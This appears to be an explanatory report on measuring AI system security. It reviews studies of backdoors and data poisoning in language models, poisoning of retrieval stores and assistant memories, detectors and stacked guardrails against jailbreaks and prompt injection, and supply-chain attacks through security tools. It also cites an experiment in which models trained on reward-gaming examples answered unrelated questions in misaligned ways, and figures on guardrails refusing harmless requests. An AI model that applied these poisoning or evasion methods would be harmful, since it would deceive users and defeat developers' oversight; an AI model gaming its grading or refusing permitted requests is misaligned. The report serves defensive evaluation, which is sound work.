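Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's pre-training data to poison it. That would make larger models, which train on more data, harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

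The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing how unpredictable the output was with and without the trigger.

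The backdoor failed at every model size tested with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Proof that less than a thousandth of a developer's data was poisoned would therefore not rule out a backdoor.

Similarly, raising the amount of clean data in the fine-tuning experiments from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the backdoor worked, as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

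Souly and colleagues deliberately planted a simple behaviour in their main experiment. Gibberish is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training, but it does little harm compared with leaking documents or writing insecure code. They also did not show that any of their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The number 250 therefore applies to one kind of behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the threshold for a more complex behaviour could be quite different.

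### When clean data strengthens the poison

The amount of clean data makes little difference in those experiments, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data helps the attacker.

In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of the small open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. A model trained for as many steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still never answered in German, so longer training does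 not explain the change.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to link the German habit to the task, which never comes up in ordinary chat. Clean examples of the same task without the habit leave the name as the better predictor. In their simplified model, the share of the habit that appears in chat is

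*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *mn*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *m* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name. With the paper's values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* = 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives 76%. The researchers picked these constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model. The model correctly implies that unrelated data shouldn't help. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared.

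The researchers also tested a more worrying behaviour, using poisoned examples in which an assistant gamed its grading criteria under an instruction to do so. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate was 15.7% under the same instruction and 4.5% under an ordinary one. A test using only the ordinary instruction would have missed the problem.

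These were small models, fine-tuned on poison the researchers had made, and nobody has shown the effect in pre-training. The result is still a good reason to distrust the common shortcut of vetting each supplier's data separately. A trial model trained on one batch may behave perfectly, but the same batch may create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with the other training data. Reading the data may not help either. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

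### Poisoned document stores and memories

An attacker can poison a document store without training a model. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) used a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and 921 factual questions. For each question, Korn planted one document supporting a chosen wrong answer. Four systems, all running on GPT-5-mini, then answered the questions.

The simplest system, which retrieves ten passages and answers in one step, gave the planted answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the poisoning. Another system, in which the model uses code to work through a larger body of text on the topic, did so for 24.4%. Both answered about 92% of the questions correctly with a clean store, so comparing their ordinary accuracy wouldn't have shown a buyer this difference, and testing GPT-5-mini by itself couldn't have shown it either.

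Korn's attacker could write to the store and knew each question and its right answer in advance. Someone who had to guess what a company's staff would ask would presumably do worse. A large store is not much protection by itself, though. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) mentions a reproduction of an older attack that became less successful as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand, but Korn's attack still worked on a much larger store with a single document per question.

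A jailbreak test wouldn't detect any of this, because a wrong answer to a factual question isn't forbidden content. To detect it, testers would have to ask about the poisoned subject and know the correct answer. If an attacker has poisoned 10 of the 100,000 questions that staff might ask, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

Some companies are already trying to poison AI assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using links to plant lasting recommendations of themselves in several assistants. According to TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions*, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts varied in effectiveness, and the companies were using them to advertise rather than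 to steal.

The method still matters for testing because a stored entry can influence later conversations on other subjects, as Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* explains. In a June article on assistants' memory, Microsoft (2026) points out that an attacker without access to memory has to succeed within a single prompt, while one with access can attack in stages. A test that starts a fresh conversation for every prompt misses the later stages. Testers would need to plant an entry in one session and look for its effects in another.

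### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Poisoning the pre-training data of a leading model is probably much harder than the experiments suggest. In its own account of the 250-document study, Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any text they control into the training set, rather than the number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one webpage could simply make that page longer. The backdoor must also survive post-training, and defenders can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a particular poison.

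Training on clean data after the poisoning can also help. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's language, then continued training on clean data only, and the backdoor slowly weakened. Clean data had the opposite effect for Clarke and colleagues, possibly because they mixed it with the poison. The evidence on post-training is less clear. Souly and colleagues cite one earlier study in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training, though in models of at most 7 billion parameters. In another, backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pre-training.

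Matsuoka found no public record of the worst case, in which a dormant implant is later triggered and causes widespread destruction, in the evidence he reviewed up to August 5, 2026. This absence is weaker evidence against such backdoors than it would be against most attacks, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave no incident to report.

Attackers could also gain access to training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for their largest model. The practical obstacles are still a good reason to doubt that anyone could easily plant a complex backdoor in a leading model. They are much less reassuring about document stores and memories, because poison placed there doesn't have to survive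 training.

### Detectors tested on planted poison

Testers who don't know an attacker's trigger can still test a detector by planting poison themselves and checking whether the detector finds it. The largest such exercise was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on poisoned and clean models that the teams had not seen.

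*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two teams reached 1.00 on language models in April 2024, but the backdoors in those models linked a fixed trigger to a fixed response, which is the easiest kind to look for.

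Detectors did worse on kinds of poisoning they were not built for. The programme's testers ran detectors from each of three rounds of image models on the other two. Several that had done well in their own round did poorly on the others, although some teams' later detectors did better across rounds. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

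However high a detector's AUC, a buyer with one model and no comparison group also needs a threshold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how easily a threshold can fail. The detector's false-alarm rate came from clean models that were all trained the same way. When the researchers trained models at a different learning rate, it flagged two of six clean ones. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run, but zero false alarms on six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

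Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers without knowing them in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training data, so the scanner draws text out of the model and checks suspicious fragments for signs of a trigger. AI News reports that it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a strong result for an unknown trigger, but zero false alarms in 13 clean models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, and even a small rate matters if poisoned models are rare.

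Suppose 100 of 100,000 published models are poisoned, and the scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 88 poisoned models and 999 clean ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. A clean result would still be useful, because it would lower the chance that a given model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000.

Both error rates could be higher for other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft says its method needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

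Prompt-injection filters can't replace such scanners. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), two filters flagged almost no prompts that contained backdoor triggers. These filters check for hostile instructions, but a trigger can be an ordinary word.

### Known origins and write access

A company could instead report what share of its training data has a known origin. Given the 250-document result, that share would have to be very high to rule out poisoning. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the poison came to about 420,000 tokens. If a developer knew the origin of 99.99% of that data, the remaining 0.01% would still be 26 million tokens, about 62 times the size of the poison.

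A known origin isn't the same as a trustworthy one, as the Wikipedia estimate shows. Reese and colleagues also say that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it uses. The share is more informative for fine-tuning, where a company may have a few thousand examples and can find out who wrote each one. It can also help in an investigation, because a developer who discovers a poisoned source can look up which models used it. (Removing the poison from a released model is a separate problem.)

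For document stores, the corresponding figure is the number of people and programs that can add or change text without review. Korn's attacker needs this write access, and could get it by editing a wiki page, uploading a file or compromising an outside source that feeds the store. Write access is easy to confuse with permission to read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists checks on the origin of documents as a defence against false answers, and rules about who may retrieve which documents as a defence of confidentiality. The invented company might have excellent retrieval rules and still file every incoming email in the assistant's store, which would let anyone who knows an employee's address add text to it.

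Counting writers shows who could attempt the attack, but not how often it would succeed. Korn's four systems gave the attacker the same access, yet success rates ranged from 24.4% to 81.9%. To find its own rate, the company could plant a hundred harmless false documents in a copy of the store, ask the matching questions, and count the wrong answers and the documents its checks caught.

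## Do more security tools make an AI system harder to attack?

The invented company's dashboard lists 12 security tools. That number could measure several things, most of which would stay the same even if no tool ever stopped an attack on the mail assistant. The table gives an invented value for each one.

| What the company counts | Invented figure | What the figure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tools bought | 12 | What the company has paid for |
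| Tools switched on | 9 | Which software is running, in whatever configuration |
| Assets covered | 95% of laptops, none of the AI assistants | Where the software is running |
| Threats on a published list with a tool assigned | 10 of 10 | That somebody has matched each threat with a tool |
| Attacks stopped | 40 of 100 test attacks that work without the tools | Resistance to those attacks |

A tool can be running and still miss an attack. The injection scanner in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) loads 34 detectors, and by default one of them skips any text of fewer than 100 tokens, which would include many emails. Companies can also rely on a tool for a threat that it handles badly. Another paper called *SoK*, a 2025 review of jailbreak guardrails (filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model), tested guardrails based on language models on 203 prompt injections. The injections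 didn't disrupt the guardrails, but the guardrails were only modestly able to filter them out. A company that considered prompt injection covered because it had a jailbreak guardrail would overestimate its protection.

Only the last row of the table is evidence of resistance, because, unlike the usual block rate, it leaves out attacks that would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around two small open chat models. One was a probe that checks the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. With Llama 2, it blocked 514 of 800 jailbreak prompts, or 64%. But Llama 2 would have refused nearly all of those prompts by itself, so the jailbreaks succeeded about as often with the probe as without it.

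The block rate is a fairer guide for some detectors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares the prompt injections that two production detectors caught with the ones they missed, and finds that roughly four in ten in each group worked. The paper criticises the detectors for not picking out the dangerous attacks, but the similar shares also mean that each detector blocked about the same proportion of working attacks as of all attacks. The protection was still weak, since 53% to 68% of working attacks got past the detectors.

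### The arithmetic of layers

Companies use several security tools, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same attack only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 90% of attacks are easy, so that each detector misses 1% of them, and 10% are hard, so that each detector misses 91%. Each detector still misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10% of attacks, and a company that tested them one at a time would see no difference from the first case. But the share that gets past all three is now

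0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 7.5%,

which is 75 times as high. An attacker who can choose will send only hard attacks, and about 75% of those get past all three detectors. Twelve detectors of this kind would still miss 32% of the hard attacks, and it would take 49 of them to bring the figure below 1%.

For two detectors that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact share of attacks that both miss:

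*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. In the example with easy and hard attacks, *ρ* is 0.81 and any two of the detectors together miss 8.3% of attacks, compared with 1% if *ρ* were zero. Misses can be correlated even when the detectors share no code or training data, if the same attacks are hard for both.

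Stacking also multiplies false alarms. If any of three detectors can block a message, and each wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail independently, the assistant loses about 3% of that mail. Requiring at least two detectors to agree before blocking a message would cut false alarms to 0.03%, but the detectors would then miss 2.8% of attacks instead of 0.1%, even if their misses were independent. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for agents that browse the web, describes the same trade-off for majority voting.

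### Stacked guardrails in experiments

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much stacking safeguards helped on Vicuna, the weaker of their two models. One of the seven safeguards was a guard model, a separate language model trained to judge prompts and answers against a safety policy. The others were two filters that check the surface of the text, two probes, a standing instruction that encourages refusals, and a program that queries the model on several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and takes a vote. An adaptive search program attacked each configuration three times on 100 harmful requests. The researchers also sent 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

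| Safeguards | Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The six others together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six tools to the guard model lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while refusals of harmless requests more than tripled. A count of tools would rate the six others six times as high as the guard model. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than the table suggests, because most of their requests don't resemble harmful ones.

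The experiment also shows why a company can't work out the strength of a stack from separate tests of its parts. The attacker beat all six of the weaker safeguards on 47% of requests when each was tested separately, but beat the six combined on 57%. The best of the six failed on 65% by itself, so combining them produced less than half of the expected gain. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. The full stack also refused 23 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused, apparently because some safeguards alter the prompt or instructions that later ones receive.

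The measured overlap between safeguards fits the example of easy and hard attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests succeeded against each pair of safeguards, excluding the guard model, and found an average correlation of 0.585. Two separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful answers are easier to get out of the model than others, even without safeguards. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association between the safeguards, which might otherwise look like a shared blind spot.

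Even the guard model's good result depended on the attacker. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, 19% of attempts got past the guard, compared with 22% when there were no safeguards. The attacker searched somewhat more against the defended model, so these figures may slightly understate how much the guard helped. *Towards Foundational Security Metrics* (Mansourzadeh and Somayaji, 2024) proposes measuring the effect of a change in defences as (*S* − *S*′)/*S*, where *S* is the attackers' success rate before the change and *S*′ the rate after it. By this measure, the guard scores 0.96 against the search program and little more than 0.1 against the rewriting model.

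Mansourzadeh and Somayaji expect most fixed defences to lose value as attackers learn. Their example is shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory, which stopped nearly all attacks of one common type until attackers found ways around it. Mansourzadeh and Somayaji also argue that no existing metric or combination of metrics can establish whether a system is secure, because each metric captures only a small aspect of security. They concede that nobody can calculate the measures they propose for a whole real system.

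All of Alotaibi and Ahmed's results come from jailbreaks within a single exchange, on small models from 2023. The evidence on injection detectors is thinner and somewhat more favourable to stacking. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compares the errors of several detectors. They all miss the most attacks in the same well-hidden category, as in the example, but they do not all fail on the same samples, and none is best everywhere. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, researchers wrote 20 short attacks to exploit the detector that skips short texts, and the scanner's other detectors caught all 20. The same scanner caught only 22 of 30 reworded injections in long business documents. With so few samples, its true detection rate for that kind of attack could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%, and knowing that the scanner has 34 detectors does not help to estimate it.

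### When a second detector helps

In Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a single tool replaced two in one case, and adding a second tool helped in another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an older system with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to the second classifier, which didn't see the prompt. Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together.

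Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the single classifier. A serious jailbreak drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The rate fell by about half, but with so few jailbreaks, a result at least this favourable to the single classifier would turn up about one time in four even if the two systems were equally robust. The single classifier also cost 50% more to run, so part of any improvement may come from using a larger model to read the answers.

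Cunningham and colleagues later combined a classifier with a probe of the protected model's internal activity. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone, and fewer than a pair of classifiers that needed more computation. The researchers had set every system to refuse the same share of ordinary chats, so the gain didn't come from refusing more. They chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

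The final system let through one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts and would have refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. That rate isn't comparable with the 83% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, which used requests that sound risky rather than ordinary traffic. The designs also differ. Any one safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack could refuse a request. Anthropic's probe instead passes suspicious exchanges to the classifier, and the system averages the two scores and applies one threshold, so a false alarm from the probe need not lead to a refusal.

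### Tools and breaches in ordinary companies

Laboratory tests can't show whether companies with more tools suffer fewer breaches. Insurers have data on this because they know which clients made claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that link security controls to real incidents, eleven of them from industry. It has no direct result on the number of tools. The closest is from a 2023 study by IBM, which sells security products, where complexity in a company's systems was associated with a larger rise in the cost of an incident than any other factor. Extra tools may add complexity, but this result is about the cost of breaches rather than their frequency, so it is only indirect evidence against buying more.

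The review's main conclusion is that how a company runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. This may be because companies didn't apply it to every account or service, or because the companies in Marsh's sample faced more capable attackers.

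More recent data from the same broker are consistent with this. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) matches clients' security self-assessments with their insurance claims. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If these reductions compound, full coverage is associated with a likelihood about a third lower than no coverage (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The share of assets covered, the third row in the table above, is therefore somewhat informative about breach risk. Knowing only whether a firm has the software is less and less informative, because 91% of firms now have it, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025).

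None of this proves that the controls caused the difference. The review cites a finding that firms with multi-factor authentication paid 69% of ransom demands after an attack, compared with 81% for firms without it. A second login step doesn't help a firm restore encrypted files, so it was probably a sign of a better-run company. Confounding can also make security look less effective than it is. Banks invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because attackers target them more. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

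Another reason for caution is that several of the studies evaluate products their publishers sell, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a study that finds its own product useless. Even so, the review found little support for buying particular products and the best support for work that is hard to sell, such as closing unneeded services and applying patches.

### What an inventory can find

The strongest argument for measuring coverage is that a missing control cannot stop an attack. In February 2024 a ransomware gang broke into Change Healthcare, which handles billing for American healthcare providers. The company had not required multi-factor authentication, had not adequately protected a remote-access portal and lacked robust backups, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance* (2024). The attack cost its parent company at least $872 million. A simple inventory of which entry points required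 multi-factor authentication could have revealed that gap beforehand.

Basic controls may also greatly help companies that lack them. The 2024 review cites a survey in which 80% of firms without six easy controls, such as strong passwords and supported software, reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42% of firms with all six. The firms themselves reported both their controls and the attacks, and those with all six were probably better run in other ways, so the controls may account for only part of the difference.

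For the mail assistant, the most useful entry in the invented table is "none of the AI assistants", because it shows the security chief where a control is missing. If the company then puts a detector on the assistant, the entry changes to full coverage, but how much safer the assistant becomes depends on which attacks the detector stops.

### Security tools as a way in

Security tools need access to whatever they protect, so an attacker who takes over a tool gets that access too. In March 2026 this happened to Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for known flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP had stolen the project's credentials, and some still worked because the project had not replaced them all after an earlier incident. According to NopalCyber (2026), the group used them on March 19 to insert malicious code into the scanner.

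LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many different language models, was one of the projects that ran Trivy whenever it built a new version. The poisoned scanner gave the attackers LiteLLM's publishing credentials, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains. On March 24 they published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. The Python package index quarantined the package about three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM normally gets about 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 425,000 in three hours, though many of those would have been older, safe versions. In July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original intrusion.

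A project with Trivy in its build process would have scored higher on a coverage report than one without a scanner. Yet the incident shows that a security tool can create a new route into an AI system. Trivy also finds flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit, so the incident doesn't show that scanning does more harm than good.

Attackers often use security products this way. In September 2026, they exploited previously unknown flaws in Check Point's firewalls and management servers and in F5's access products, according to *Attackers hit Check Point Management Servers and Spark firewalls* (Zorz, 2026). That month, state-backed and ransomware groups were also exploiting flaws in Cisco's firewall management product, according to *Cisco FMC bugs exploited by nation-state and ransomware actors* (Zorz, 2026).

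Insurance claims suggest that attackers often get in through security tools. Many companies use a virtual private network (VPN) to give staff secure access from outside. In 2025, 73% of ransomware attacks on clients of the insurer At-Bay started with a VPN, according to At-Bay (2026). Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports a share of 38% for 2023. At-Bay also found in its 2024 data that clients running a VPN on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or none, which suggests that the high share isn't only due to most companies having a VPN.

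At-Bay sells security services along with insurance, and companies that run their own VPN may be larger or have older systems, so the VPN itself may explain only part of that gap. The cause is also uncertain in an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights*. It found that users of one email security gateway made more claims than other companies, possibly because they had misconfigured it or because its protections were failing.

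The value of another tool depends on how many attacks it stops that the existing tools miss, and on how likely attackers are to get in through the tool itself. Suppose the mail assistant has a 5% chance of a serious compromise in a year, and a new detector would stop a tenth of the attacks that now succeed. The detector would lower that chance by about half a percentage point. If attackers have more than about a 0.5% chance of getting in through the detector during the year, the company is safer without it. A thirteenth tool that mostly catches what the first twelve already catch would stop far fewer than a tenth of those attacks, but the company would still have to give it access to the mail.

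## Do short patch times make an AI system harder to attack?

The invented company's dashboard shows a median patch time of 6 days. That figure is most useful for ordinary software, where correcting a mistake in the code removes the flaw. The mail assistant depends on much software of this kind, including a web server, a mail program and the libraries that connect the model to both. An attacker who gets in through an unpatched server can read the company's documents without sending any input to the model.

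On November 24, 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were faster and more persistent but exploited no new weaknesses. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Patching quickly is a large part of that practice. However, the NCSC was describing the use of AI to break into systems, not attacks on the models inside them. It also knows only about attacks that somebody noticed, which probably leaves out some of the most skilful.

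### How much speed is worth

Attackers can learn from a patch, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. AI speeds up that comparison. *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a guide for security chiefs, puts the time to exploitation at hours in one passage and minutes in another. Its main evidence is a chart by Sergej Epp, Sysdig's security chief. The fastest cases may not be typical. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found.

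The value of a short patch time depends on how fast attackers are. Suppose that half of all unpatched systems come under attack within *h* days of a flaw's disclosure, half of the remainder within the next *h* days, and so on. The chance that an attack arrives before a patch on day *T* is then

1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*).

| Time to patch | Chance of an earlier attack if *h* is 30 days | Chance of an earlier attack if *h* is 1 day |
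|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 6 days | 13% | 98% |
| 3 days | 7% | 88% |
| 12 hours | 1% | 29% |

A company gains a lot against slow attackers by patching in 6 days instead of the customary 30, but it gains almost nothing against fast ones until it can patch within a day or so. A company whose patch time hasn't changed since last year may therefore be much easier to attack now. On December 1 the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch in hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

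### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in.

On August 11, the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The maintainers prepared a fix in secret and planned to publish it on October 22. Word leaked on October 20. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and the maintainers moved the release up to October 21, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

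Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that large-scale attempts began shortly after the release. By October 26 attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass exploitation. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) concluded on October 30 that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

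Fast patching probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. If the attack had worked easily on any unpatched server, attackers would still have had plenty of targets. The attack may have been hard to use at scale, or some victims may not have noticed it yet.

Some of the delay on patch day came from operators trying to find out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. For them, a long patch time would mainly have reflected a poor inventory of their software.

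PHP2Shell also shows how much a patch time depends on when the clock starts.

| Start of the clock | Time until the release of October 21 |
|---|---|
| First signs of one of the flaws, in 2024 | At least 21 months |
| Report of a working attack, August 11 | 71 days |
| First known exploitation attempt, October 17 | 4 days |
| Public release of the fix, October 21 | 0 days |

A website owner who updated immediately could report a patch time of zero, even though attackers had known about the flaws for at least four days. The gap was far longer for a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers. A hosting company saw attempts to exploit it about 64 days before the public warning of April 28, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). A competitor who patched one day after the warning would have recorded a patch time of one day,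 even though attackers had known about the flaw for about 65 days.

The end of the period can be just as uncertain. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the PHP project released another set of critical patches in November, one of which dealt with an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. A company that closed its ticket in October had therefore done so before the flaw was fully fixed.

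Delaying a fix can be sensible for a flaw that is hard to exploit, since a rushed change can break working websites. After the emergency release, the PHP Foundation left a third, related flaw for a routine update because exploiting it needs "a very unlikely combination" of settings, according to *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026). But the maintainers had made a similar judgement about the original flaw in 2024, when they knew of no practical way to exploit it and every possible fix had serious drawbacks. Work stalled for months, which the foundation now calls "a structural failure", and researchers using AI then found a way to exploit the flaw. Maintainers who postpone a fix should therefore set a date for checking whether the flaw is still hard to exploit.

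### The flaws that the average leaves out

Companies usually calculate patch time from the flaws they have fixed. Suppose a team knows of 100 flaws. It fixed 80 of them in 5 days each, and the other 20 are still open after 200 days. The mean patch time is 5 days. To measure exposure, multiply the number of flaws by the days each was open:

fixed flaws: 80 × 5 = 400 flaw-days
open flaws: 20 × 200 = 4,000 flaw-days

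The open flaws account for 4,000 of the 4,400 flaw-days of exposure, or 91%, but the mean patch time excludes them. If the team fixes all 20 on day 200, the mean rises from 5 days to 44, even though the system is now safer. A manager with a patch-time target therefore has an incentive to leave old flaws unfixed.

The median doesn't solve this. It is 5 days both for the fixed flaws and for all 100, because more than half were fixed quickly. A better report would give the share of all known flaws still open after 30 days (here 20%) or the total flaw-days. Flaw-days are still crude, because they give a harmless flaw on an isolated machine the same weight as one that exposes the customer list.

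Software that no longer receives updates has the same effect. Greig reports an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, disclosed versions too old for official patches. Nobody has confirmed that all of these systems were vulnerable, but any that were can't get an official fix. They would be missing from an average of completed repairs unless their owners upgraded or replaced them.

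### Why the number of flaws is no substitute

Boards often see the number of vulnerabilities alongside patch time. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that these counts cover the flaws people have found and fixed, not the flaws that exist. It compares two aeroplanes. The first plane's mechanic reports that a thorough inspection found no problems. The second plane's mechanic has a ten-year record of every fault she repaired, how it arose and what she did to prevent another. Most passengers would prefer the second plane, even though the first would score better on a count of faults.

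Vulnerability counts also rise when flaws become easier to find. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, only three of which warranted an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. The search therefore adds either 271 or 3 to the count, depending on whether the count includes flaws outside the catalogue. The maintainers of Linux's core patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn, which probably made Linux safer even though it raised the count.

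Punishing people for high counts gives them a reason to stop looking. The article instead proposes measuring how often a project repeats its mistakes:

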